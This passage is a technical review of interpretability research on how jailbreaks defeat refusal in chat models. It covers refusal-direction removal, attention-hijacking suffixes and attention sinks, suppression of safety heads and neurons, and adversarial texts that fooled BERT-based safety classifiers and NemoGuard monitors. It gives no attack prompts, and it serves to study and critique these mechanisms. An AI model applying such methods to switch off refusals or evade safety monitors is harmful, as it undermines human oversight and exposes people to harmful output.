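The same study also compared the models' internal representations, using two measures of how similarly two networks arrange the same set of prompts. The reinforcement-trained models stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in later layers, while the fine-tuned ones drifted furthest. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was a hundred times higher for fine-tuning, so the extra drift may reflect larger updates rather than imitation itself.

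Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair the models. Let v be the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let α = h·v measure how far an internal state h extends along it. The repair changes only that amount:

h_patched = h_attacked + λ(α_original − α_attacked)v

Setting λ = 1 restores the state's original value along v exactly, and a larger λ overshoots it. The comparison used the best results from the different layers and strengths tested. Refusals returned strongly in the models whose refusal direction had been removed, partly in those trained with reinforcement learning, and essentially not at all in those that had been fine-tuned.

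The repair was almost certain to work in the first case, because it puts back what the edit took out. Its failure after fine-tuning has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed other directions that matter for refusal, or it may have changed the later components that turn this direction into a refusal. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that fine-tuning causes a broad, distributed drift that a targeted repair is much less able to undo, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

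### Different side effects, possibly the same cause

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on data that included some harmful examples reduced refusals more in three of the models, and removing the refusal direction reduced them more in the other three. Average scores on general tasks fell by 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after removal. The clearest case is a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-3.1-8B, which had similar refusal rates after the two attacks (21.7% and 26.2%). Its general scores fell by 14.3% after fine-tuning and 1.1% after removal, and 91.3% of its summaries contained factual inconsistencies after fine-tuning, compared with 22.7% after removal.

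Qwen3-4B-Thinking is an exception to this pattern. Removal reduced its general ability more than fine-tuning did (5.4% against 2.8%) and stopped fewer refusals. The comparison is also confounded, because 98% of the fine-tuning examples were harmless and came from a book-completion dataset. Training a chat model to continue books could make it worse at summarizing and following instructions even without any harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone would show how much of the damage they cause.

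Two attacks with clearly different side effects may still stop refusals for the same reason. In the invented model with components A and B, suppose that reinforcement learning only pushes A to −1, while fine-tuning does the same and also damages the parts that handle arithmetic. The two resulting models would score very differently on arithmetic tests, but the change in A would explain the missing refusals in both.

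To show that the causes differ, researchers need more direct evidence about refusal. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning on openly harmful examples with fine-tuning that gives the model a new identity. They divided refusal into stages and found that the openly harmful examples strongly disrupted the model's ability to recognize harm, whereas the change of identity did not. Both disrupted the later stages, but in different ways, so two attacks can work through different mechanisms even when both use fine-tuning.

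### Causal graphs of prompt features

Behaviour is better suited to showing which features of a prompt matter. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful requests to make 5,000 prompts. They sent these to seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled each prompt for 37 features, such as the number of steps in the task or whether the model is given an admirable character to play, and sorted the replies into five types. An algorithm then learned a graph with arrows between features and from features to replies. Prior assumptions ruled out most possible arrows, and the algorithm kept 213 of the remaining 628.

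The leading direct causes of harmful answers included the type of encryption, a positive character, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. Three of these four are also among the leading causes of refusals. The two lists can overlap because a feature that makes harmful answers more likely should make refusals less likely. A feature's place on the list therefore doesn't show whether it makes harmful answers more or less likely.

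The 35,000 attempts are also less evidence than they seem, because the 37 template features vary only between templates, and there are only 100 templates. If templates with many steps also tend to assign a character, it is hard to separate the effects of the two features. An experimenter could separate them with a factorial design, in which each feature is switched on and off independently.

In one of two checks, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that features no longer matched outcomes, and the graph shrank from 213 arrows to 78. Shuffling destroys correlations of every kind, so this shows only that the original data contained some, though they take it as evidence of causal links.

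Their rewriting test is better because it intervenes on the supposed causes. They trained a model to strengthen those causes in a prompt, and compared the results with padding of about the same length. On Qwen, rewriting raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 28.0%, while the two kinds of padding reached 23.8% and 24.7%. On Llama 3 8B, rewriting raised it from 14.3% to 15.1%, and padding lowered it slightly. Length therefore doesn't explain the gain on Qwen. A rewrite that strengthened features the graph treats as irrelevant would have been a closer control, since any fluent rewriting might help.

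Such a ranking helps researchers who study a model's internals choose which pairs of prompts to compare. It doesn't show where in the model to look, because the graph has no variable for a head, a layer or a direction, and two models with quite different internals could produce the same graph.

The invented model shows why more replies wouldn't help. If one attack pushes A to −1 and another pushes B to −1, the refusal score is 1 in both cases and the model answers. A researcher could use replies to tell the attacks apart only if A and B also had different roles outside refusal. If B helped with arithmetic, for example, wrong sums after an attack would point to B, but only for a researcher who already knew about that role from experiments on B itself.

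## Recording activity during successful attacks

To record activity, a researcher runs the model on a plain request and on its attacked version, saves the internal states from both runs, and compares them. Recording doesn't change the model, so a researcher can record every head, MLP and layer in one pass. In the invented model, a researcher can see from the recorded outputs of A and B which of them an attack lowered.

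In a real model, an attack alters thousands of states, and a component can change for different reasons. It may carry the attack's effect, as A does. It may change as a consequence of that effect, since later components begin to prepare an answer once the refusal score has dropped. Or it may respond to the story or gibberish around the request and have no influence on refusal. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a recording alone, so they often add a light intervention, such as cutting one route or scaling one signal, to test what they saw.

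### Suffixes that capture attention

Optimised suffixes suit this kind of comparison because they leave the wording of the request unchanged. Since attention runs only backwards, a suffix can affect the reply only through later positions, starting with the template tokens that close the user's turn.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much these template tokens take from the suffix in chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, they could separate out the suffix's part exactly. For a given layer, let

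a = everything the attention block writes at a template token

c = the part of a that the heads bring from the suffix

Dominance is essentially the dot product c · a, scaled by the size of a. It is high when the suffix contributes a lot in the direction of the block's total output. Optimised suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of comparable prompts, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. Suffixes that worked on more requests also showed stronger hijacking.

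Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens made the attacks fail. Part of this result was inevitable, because information moves between positions only through attention. Without it, the model computes the first token of its reply almost as if the suffix weren't there. The test does show that the suffix can't make the attack succeed later in the reply, even though the reply's tokens can still attend to it. A gentler intervention, which damped the largest contributions to the template tokens, at least halved attack success and reduced general ability only slightly.

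*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) suggests why suffixes attract so much attention. An attention sink is a token that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its meaning. Punctuation and the marker that opens a text are often sinks, and tokens in optimised suffixes tend to become sinks too. In relative terms, amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the largest gain must have started from a rate below 27%, in a setting where the attack usually failed. Success rose and fell with the strength of the sinks, which is much better evidence of a cause than their presence in a recording. The study attributes the effect to the sinks' output, which slightly lowers the residual stream's alignment with the refusal direction in each layer.

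An attack can also succeed without drawing much attention from the model. *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) describes jailbreaks that append only end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attention outputs of these tokens were far lower than those of an optimised suffix. The paper's explanation is that the tokens work because they are less likely to distract the model from the request, which is nearly the reverse of hijacking.

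### A different account from safety classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examines the same kind of suffix on four classifiers from the BERT family, which label a text as safe or unsafe instead of replying to it. The researchers patched activations between runs and found a two-stage circuit. Early MLPs at the suffix positions build up a misleading signal. Attention then carries this signal to the rest of the text through the keys at the suffix tokens, the vectors that determine how much other tokens attend to them. Suffixes from independent searches converged on the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers worked out what these neurons respond to and used this to write readable adversarial texts, which also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times the size of the classifiers. This success suggests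 that the neurons contribute to the misclassification, since neurons that merely changed during an attack would have been a poor guide to writing new ones.

The attention and MLP accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different parts of what could be one path. The contribution c depends on the vectors at the suffix tokens, which already contain whatever earlier MLPs added there, so a signal that starts in an MLP and travels by attention would show up as high dominance. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the role of MLPs open. The sinks may also depend on MLPs. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that the first-layer MLP and two parts of the attention mechanism together help to create the sink in GPT-2-style models, but that models built without any one of the three still form sinks.

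The circuit found in the classifiers may not exist in chat models. BERT models are small, usually with a few hundred million parameters, and their tokens attend in both directions. A suffix can therefore change the states at the request's tokens, which is impossible in a chat model. An attack on a classifier also has to change only one label, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model start a reply and keep it going. Nor does all the evidence from classifiers point to MLPs. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) patched toxicity classifiers under a different attack and identified a set of vulnerable attention heads. Zeroing these heads improved accuracy on attacked texts and preserved it on ordinary ones. But the search was for heads, so it could hardly have found neurons.

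To test how much early MLPs and attention each contribute to a suffix attack on a chat model, a researcher could run the model on a successful suffix and an ineffective one of the same length. Swapping only the early MLP outputs at the suffix tokens between the two runs, with the attention weights held fixed, would show how much of the effect begins in those MLPs. Swapping only the attention weights would show how much depends on attention.

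### Two heads under seven jailbreaks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for individual components that contribute to refusal or agreement in five chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their paper, *JailbreakScope*, extends their preprint *JailbreakLens* (2024). For each attention head and MLP, they computed its direct contribution to the score of a refusing token, such as "Sorry", minus its contribution to the score of an agreeing token, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B-Chat, head 14 of layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and head 4 of layer 26 contributed most to agreement on harmless ones.

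They then recorded both heads under seven jailbreaks. The readings below, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, are scaled so that each head scores 1 on the requests that normally activate it:

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
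| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting inside a task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Encryption (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Mutated templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal components and enhance the agreement components, but their own figures don't support the claim about refusal. The refusal head is as active under the suffix and PAIR as it is on a plain harmful request. In Vicuna-7B, the corresponding head also keeps its full output under ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. Something other than suppression of the refusal head must therefore explain why these attacks succeed.

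The agreement head doesn't fully explain how the attacks differ. GCG and PAIR produce nearly the same activity in both the agreement head and the refusal head, but when He and colleagues decoded the residual stream into words, their GCG example ended with agreeing words ranked highest, while their PAIR example gave only refusing words. Some other component must cause this difference. AutoDAN barely affects the agreement head. In one AutoDAN example that the researchers followed token by token, the model began with a refusal while the refusal head was strongly active, then went on to help after the head's activity faded. Recording activity only at the first token would not have shown this change.

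Both heads are in late layers, as expected from a method that counts only what a component contributes directly to the output tokens. A head that acts through later heads gets little or no credit. Yin and colleagues studied the same Llama 2 model and found that the heads jailbreaks suppress are mostly in early layers. Both findings can be correct if the early heads influence the late ones.

He and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read an internal state, to separate harmless from harmful prompts. Across jailbreak prompts, the probe's probability that the prompt was safe correlated with the shift in the two heads, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 in the five models. These are substantial, but some correlation was to be expected because the heads write into the residual stream that the probe reads, and because the researchers chose the two output tokens by finding which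 words lay furthest along the probe's direction. The correlations give little evidence about which change comes first.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The probes in *JailbreakScope* read the last token of the prompt, and He and colleagues describe the result as the model's perception of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that description in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template closes the user's turn.

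The informative cases were the harmful requests that the models answered and the harmless requests that they refused. At the last instruction token, these requests still grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the last prompt token they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. A probe at the last prompt token may therefore be detecting the coming refusal more than the harm.

Subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction changed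 the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The two directions clearly do different things, but the second result has a less interesting possible explanation. The refusal direction may simply promote negative words, which would keep the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement of harm. This possibility came up when a reader questioned the design under the researchers' online summary. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting tokens that express refusal.

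The refusal signal fell overall under jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. This fits the results for Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models, which answered requests that they rated as harmful. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) takes its directions from the same two positions but reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins, so the harmfulness signal may survive only certain attacks.

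Reading harm at the last instruction token is also a problem because that token differs between requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained how far prompts extended along a harm direction. If harmful examples end in a full stop more often and harmless ones in a question mark, part of the apparent harm signal will be punctuation. With an optimised suffix, the last instruction token is part of the suffix. But the signal doesn't depend only on the last token. Among prompts with the same last token, how far each prompt extended along the direction still correlated well between models trained in the same way, with a mean correlation of 0.74.

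How researchers describe a change in activity also depends on what they compare it with. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes internal states using a large set of labelled concepts. At the last template token before the reply, optimised suffixes moved the internal states of several models towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests in cipher. For the same kind of attack, the probes used by He and colleagues often classify the prompt as safe, at least in the early layers. A model about to answer a harmful request resembles one answering a harmless request in some respects and one producing harmful text in others, so neither label is enough to identify what the attack disrupted.

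### Predicting success from the prompt

If every jailbreak worked through the same internal change, a probe trained to detect that change in some jailbreaks should also detect it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 10,800 attempts, 10,500 of them from applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The other 300 are presumably the requests without an attack. Their probes used the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed.

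Successes and failures were equally common in the data, so guessing would have been right half the time. Probes trained on all the methods were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the missing method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, than on the other models.

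Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. This counts against one shared mechanism, but less strongly than it first appears, because a probe can predict success without detecting a mechanism. Some methods hardly ever worked and others worked often. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe that only identified the method from its style could therefore predict the outcome fairly well, but it would have no basis for predicting whether a new method would succeed. A better test would be whether the probes can pick out the successes among prompts that all use one method.

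Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) reports such a failure for malicious instructions that reach a model through its tools. A linear probe didn't find the relevant information at layers where patching clearly affected the output. But behavioural evidence favours more than one mechanism. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks which assign the model a persona transfer to other models far more often than ciphers do.

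The probes also served as a guide for interventions. For a linear probe with weights w, Kirch and colleagues replaced the state h at every token in a middle layer with

h′ = h ± αw

where α sets the strength. For nonlinear probes, they adjusted h in small steps until the probe's output approached a target. On 100 plain harmful requests, steering with a small neural-network probe nearly doubled the attack success rate, and steering the other way reduced it by more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. Linear probes had weaker effects. The researchers kept only settings that left scores on a general knowledge test about the same, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation.

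The probes evidently found something that can affect refusal. But the requests in this experiment contained no jailbreak, so the result doesn't show how real attacks succeed, just as pushing B to −1 in the invented model doesn't.

### A jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Such research on deployed commercial models is much rarer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model of unpublished size that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They could then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which traces how features influence one another and the next token. The substitute is imperfect, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing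 the features in the original model.

One of their cases is a prompt that hides the name of a weapon in the first letters of a series of words, then asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, gave a sentence of instructions, and then refused. According to the graph, separate groups of features extracted the letters, and each group directly promoted its own part of the output. Features for a dangerous request became active only once the model could read the full word in its own reply. Even then, the model did not refuse until it started the next sentence, because features that favour grammatical continuity kept the current one going. When the researchers suppressed punctuation, which made it harder to end the sentence, Haiku gave more of the harmful answer.

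A recording at the first token of this reply would show little refusal activity. The graph suggests that nothing had yet triggered refusal, though the recording alone could be mistaken for evidence that the attack had suppressed it. At that token, the weakness lay in how the model read the prompt, and a few tokens later it lay in the competition between grammar and refusal. Which component failed therefore depends on the token, even within one reply.

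A failed jailbreak would be a useful comparison here because, unlike a plain request, it can share the odd wording of a successful one. Chen and Lindsey (2025) examined such a case in a short follow-up in *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic's team presents the follow-up as preliminary work.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases come from these successes. The method also holds attention patterns fixed from the original run, so a graph can show what a head passed on but not why it attended to one token rather than another. This limitation matters for jailbreaks because, if an optimised suffix captured Haiku's attention, the graph would trace the effects through MLP features without explaining how the suffix captured it.

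## Removing or suppressing components

Researchers test whether a recorded change in a component matters by altering the component's output directly, usually on a plain harmful request, and checking whether the model still refuses. Two groups did this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and called their edits ablations, but they edited different heads in different ways, which may be why their results seem to conflict. One group edited eight heads and got answers to 95% of harmful requests, while the other edited twenty and got almost none.

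### What each edit leaves behind

An attention head adds a vector o to the residual stream at each position i. The common edits replace o with something else:

| Edit | What the head writes afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Zeroing | Nothing |
| Mean replacement | Its average output over many prompts |
| Flattened attention | (1/i) · Σ_{j≤i} W_OV · x_j |
| Suppression | o − αr, where r points towards refusal and α sets the strength |

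Setting a head's output to zero can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to refusal, because the head may write much the same vector on every prompt and later layers may depend on it. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) sets neurons to an average activation instead. In the ten vision-language models it covers, the edited state kept more than 99.5% of its original length on average. The paper counts a neuron as a safety neuron only if it affects refusal significantly more than a set of 300 control neurons.

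Flattening attention keeps the head active but makes it weight all tokens equally, so its output is an average over the whole text. Suppression can have a stronger effect than removal, because the head's output may then point away from refusal.

If zeroing a head stops refusals, the refusals depended on the head's usual output. Suppressing a head may cause a much larger change than removing its normal contribution, so if refusals stop, this shows only that the model couldn't compensate for a change of that size. In the two-component example, the model still refused with A set to zero but stopped refusing with A set to −1.

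### The first safety heads and safety neurons

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, flattened the attention of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one at a time. Most heads had no effect on refusals, but a few had a large effect. In another test, they flattened the head that most changed the model's next-token probabilities for each harmful request. This raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. Flattening a single head chosen for a whole set of requests worked about as well in Llama 2. Editing more than about three heads made the attack less successful because the model began to write nonsense, which the judge counted as failure.

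They also tried scaling a head's output down to almost nothing, which is close to zeroing. The table gives the average rise in attack success in Llama 2, in percentage points, over groups of one to five heads and on two sets of requests:

| How they chose the heads | Flattened attention | Output scaled to near zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the whole set of requests | 63 and 68 | 0 and 2 |
| For each request separately | 50 and 46 | 30 and 22 |

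The first row is weaker evidence than it looks that removal and flattening do different things. Each kind of edit produced its own ranking of the heads, and the two top-ten lists hardly overlap, so the comparison probably changes the heads as well as the edit. The second row shows that removal can stop refusals too, if researchers look for the right heads for each request.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's, the chat model stayed almost as safe as before. The ability of these heads to pick out harmful content therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, and safety training may have changed other parts of the model to respond to what the heads detect. If so, a head can be essential for refusal even though safety training hardly changed it.

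In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) added safety to models that lacked it, rather than removing it. They trained three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) to follow instructions, then gave them safety training. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activity differed before and after the safety training. While the version without safety training wrote a reply, they overwrote the activity of the top-ranked neurons at every token with activity from the safety-trained version. Overwriting about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance, as scored by a separate model. Overwriting random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

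This result is limited evidence about ordinary chat models, because the training method could only rescale activity inside the MLPs. Anything the safety training changed had to be there. Most developers' safety training also changes attention, so the attention heads could account for some of the difference between their models before and after it. Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons that matter most for safety overlap heavily with those that matter most for helpfulness, but the two require different activity from the shared neurons. Removing these neurons could therefore damage ordinary answers as well as refusals.

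### Suppressing the heads that attacks weaken

Zhou and colleagues looked for heads that support refusal on plain requests. Yin and colleagues instead asked which heads change when a jailbreak succeeds. They took a refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backwards through the weights of the attention heads. This gave each head h its own direction r_h, and its score on a prompt was

s_h = o_h · r_h

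where o_h is the head's output at the end of the instruction. A high score means that the head contributes to refusal, at least in a linear approximation that leaves out the MLPs.

They then compared the distributions of each head's scores on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. Their measure was the overlap of two distributions p₁ and p₂,

OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

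which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. They first kept heads whose scores on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. If a head's scores on plain and attacked harmful requests also overlapped by less than 0.5, the attack had changed it, and they classified it by the direction of the change. The results, with the effect of suppressing the weakened heads on plain requests, were these:

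| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Weakened by attack | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened by attack | 17 | 19 |
| Attack success, 8 weakened heads suppressed | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Attack success, all weakened heads suppressed | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Attack success, as many random heads suppressed | 4.0% | 10.2% |

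Before the edit, the models answered almost none of these requests. Success rose steeply over the first eight heads and then levelled off, as one would expect if refusal depends on a threshold. The number of weakened heads depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama 3, it is 7 at a cutoff of 0.4 and 45 at 0.6. The ranking of heads is much more stable than the groups.

The random controls are good evidence that the choice of heads matters, but they could be stricter. More than 60% of the weakened heads are in the first four layers, where a change passes through nearly the whole model before it reaches the output. A closer control would use random heads from the same layers, changed by the same amount.

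The edit also may not match a real attack in strength. It subtracts a fixed multiple of r_h from the head's output, and the researchers chose the multiple because smaller values did almost nothing and larger ones destabilised the text. They did not base it on the heads' outputs during a jailbreak, so an attack might weaken the same heads much less and succeed mainly through something else. Patching in the heads' outputs from real attacks would test this.

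The classification also describes only the few attacks that succeeded. The researchers kept a request only if the model refused the plain version and answered the attacked one. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, 176 passed this filter for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2, a rate they give as 2–3%. If failed attacks weaken the same heads just as much, the weakening can't explain why the others succeeded.

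Yin and colleagues go further in their lay summary for the conference, describing the weakened components as important for triggering refusal. Zeroing the heads would help test that claim.

### Heads that stay active during a jailbreak

The heads that attacks strengthen are mostly in layers 5 to 12, and Yin and colleagues interpret them as a source of harm signals that survive the attack. The surviving signal is weaker, since jailbreaks reduced average activity in the middle layers by about 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3 compared with plain harmful requests. Suppressing the strengthened heads during jailbreaks lowered the remaining activity by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

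It is also unclear how much the strengthened heads respond to harm. On the words of the original request, they behaved much like the weakened heads. The text that the attack adds raised the strengthened heads' scores and lowered the weakened heads' scores. The extra activity could therefore be a reaction to the style of a jailbreak.

Information about harm still survives somewhere in the model. A detector that reads a wider set of internal signals, with no extra training, scored 0.888 for Llama-3-8B on ten benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. Judging prompts by whether the model refused them scored 0.797, and WildGuard, a separately trained safety classifier, scored 0.880. These scores fit the evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. They don't show that the strengthened heads carry this information, because the detector also uses many other heads.

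### Twenty heads that the models could do without

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, chose heads by where they attend. For each head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, they measured how much of its attention goes to the system prompt while the model writes its reply. The heads with the largest shares were their candidates for safety heads. They then zeroed the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 and sent each model 50 harmful requests:

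| Model | Refusals before the edit | Refusals lost, 5 to 20 heads zeroed | Refusals lost, 20 random heads zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on attention in the same layers succeeded on two of the three models. Srivastava and Panda conclude that safety depends on where these heads attend, and that the heads are not removable safety components. They argue that if a head is removed, the rest of the model compensates, but if the head attends to the wrong text, later layers use its misleading output as if it were sound.

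The null result is convincing within limits. One lost refusal in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, still far below 95%. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases, so they would have counted a reply that opened with an apology and then helped as a refusal. But damage to the model's language would have made the edit look more effective.

The conflict with Yin and colleagues has two obvious explanations. One is that the edits differ, since zeroing removes a head's contribution while suppression adds a contribution against refusal. An added contribution can have a very large effect when its strength is freely chosen. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that fixing one MLP neuron at a chosen value stopped most refusals in seven models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

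The other explanation is that Srivastava and Panda zeroed the wrong heads. Attention weights show which tokens a head reads but not what it writes, so a head that reads the system prompt might be tracking format or tone. Safety-trained models also refuse many harmful requests without a system prompt, so those refusals must depend on something else. In both studies, many of the heads are in the first layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they may be different heads. Yin and colleagues give one weakened head from that model as an example, and it isn't among Srivastava and Panda's twenty.

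The choice of heads probably explains at least part of the conflict, because Zhou and colleagues stopped some refusals by choosing heads for that purpose and scaling their outputs to near zero. The attention attack doesn't resolve the conflict, because it may also have affected other heads in those layers. The missing experiments would apply each study's edit to the other's heads in the Llama model that both used. If zeroing Yin and colleagues' heads also stopped refusals, the choice of heads would explain most of the conflict. If suppressing Srivastava and Panda's heads stopped refusals, the kind of edit would explain most of it.

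### How far other components make up the loss

Research outside safety supports the claim that other components take over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer while a language model was recalling a fact, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a small base model, on a million tokens of its training data. Other components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing a head usually still left a small, noticeable change in the output.

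If refusal works in a similar way, zeroing an important head should at least lower a continuous refusal score. Srivastava and Panda counted only lost refusals, so they could have missed such a drop. A clear drop would suggest that the heads matter and have backups, while no change would suggest that they had little to do with refusal.

Self-repair alone doesn't explain why suppression works where zeroing fails, because backup components may react to a suppressed head just as they do to a missing one. The suppression must also be too strong for them to offset, so its strength matters even more. To look for backups directly, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats its whole search after finding a first set of neurons, so that backup neurons can show up in a later round.

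### Neurons that change only the wording

An edit can pass nearly every causal test on a refusal score and still not make the model helpful to an attacker. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B. They ran the model on harmful requests and on slightly altered copies, and gave each MLP neuron n an importance of

I_n = c_n · Δa_n

Here c_n measures how strongly the neuron's output favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin an agreeable reply, and Δa_n is the change in the neuron's activity between the two versions. They selected the top 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons, and all 50 of them were in the last fifth of its layers.

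Zeroing these 50 neurons reduced the refusal score by 64% on the requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 other requests. Zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed the score by 0.2%. When the researchers copied the neurons' activity from harmful requests into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. Restoring the neurons' original activity on the altered requests fully restored the refusal score.

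By these measures, the neurons are necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they evidently control how the model words a refusal far more than whether it helps. When Liu and colleagues zeroed them and read the full replies to 520 harmful requests, only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or dangerous, and in another 18%, the reply was hedged or unclear.

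The same paper reports that the edit turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That count covers only the first 60 tokens of replies to the original search requests, and it probably treats many of the warnings as compliance. The gap between 12 of 14 and 3 of 520 shows how much a causal claim can depend on the judge.

A similar edit reduced the refusal score by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing 1,000 neurons in the Llama model turned all 12 refusals into apparent compliance, but about half of the replies were degraded. In Qwen3-4B, the edit had the opposite effect on requests about suicide, changing 7 of 17 replies from unclear to refusals. A neuron that supports refusals on average may therefore weaken them for particular requests.

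### Heads that work against refusal

Most of these experiments assume that a model answers a harmful request because something that supports refusal has failed, but another component could also have overridden the refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's internal state and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose while the model considered a harmful request, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and begin the answer.

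To find the cause, they fed each attention head's output to the probe separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the prediction away from refusal. Zeroing about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before that, two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had success rates of 19–38% on the same two benchmarks. So removing a component can make a model refuse more, and an attack could in principle succeed by strengthening such heads without changing the ones that support refusal.

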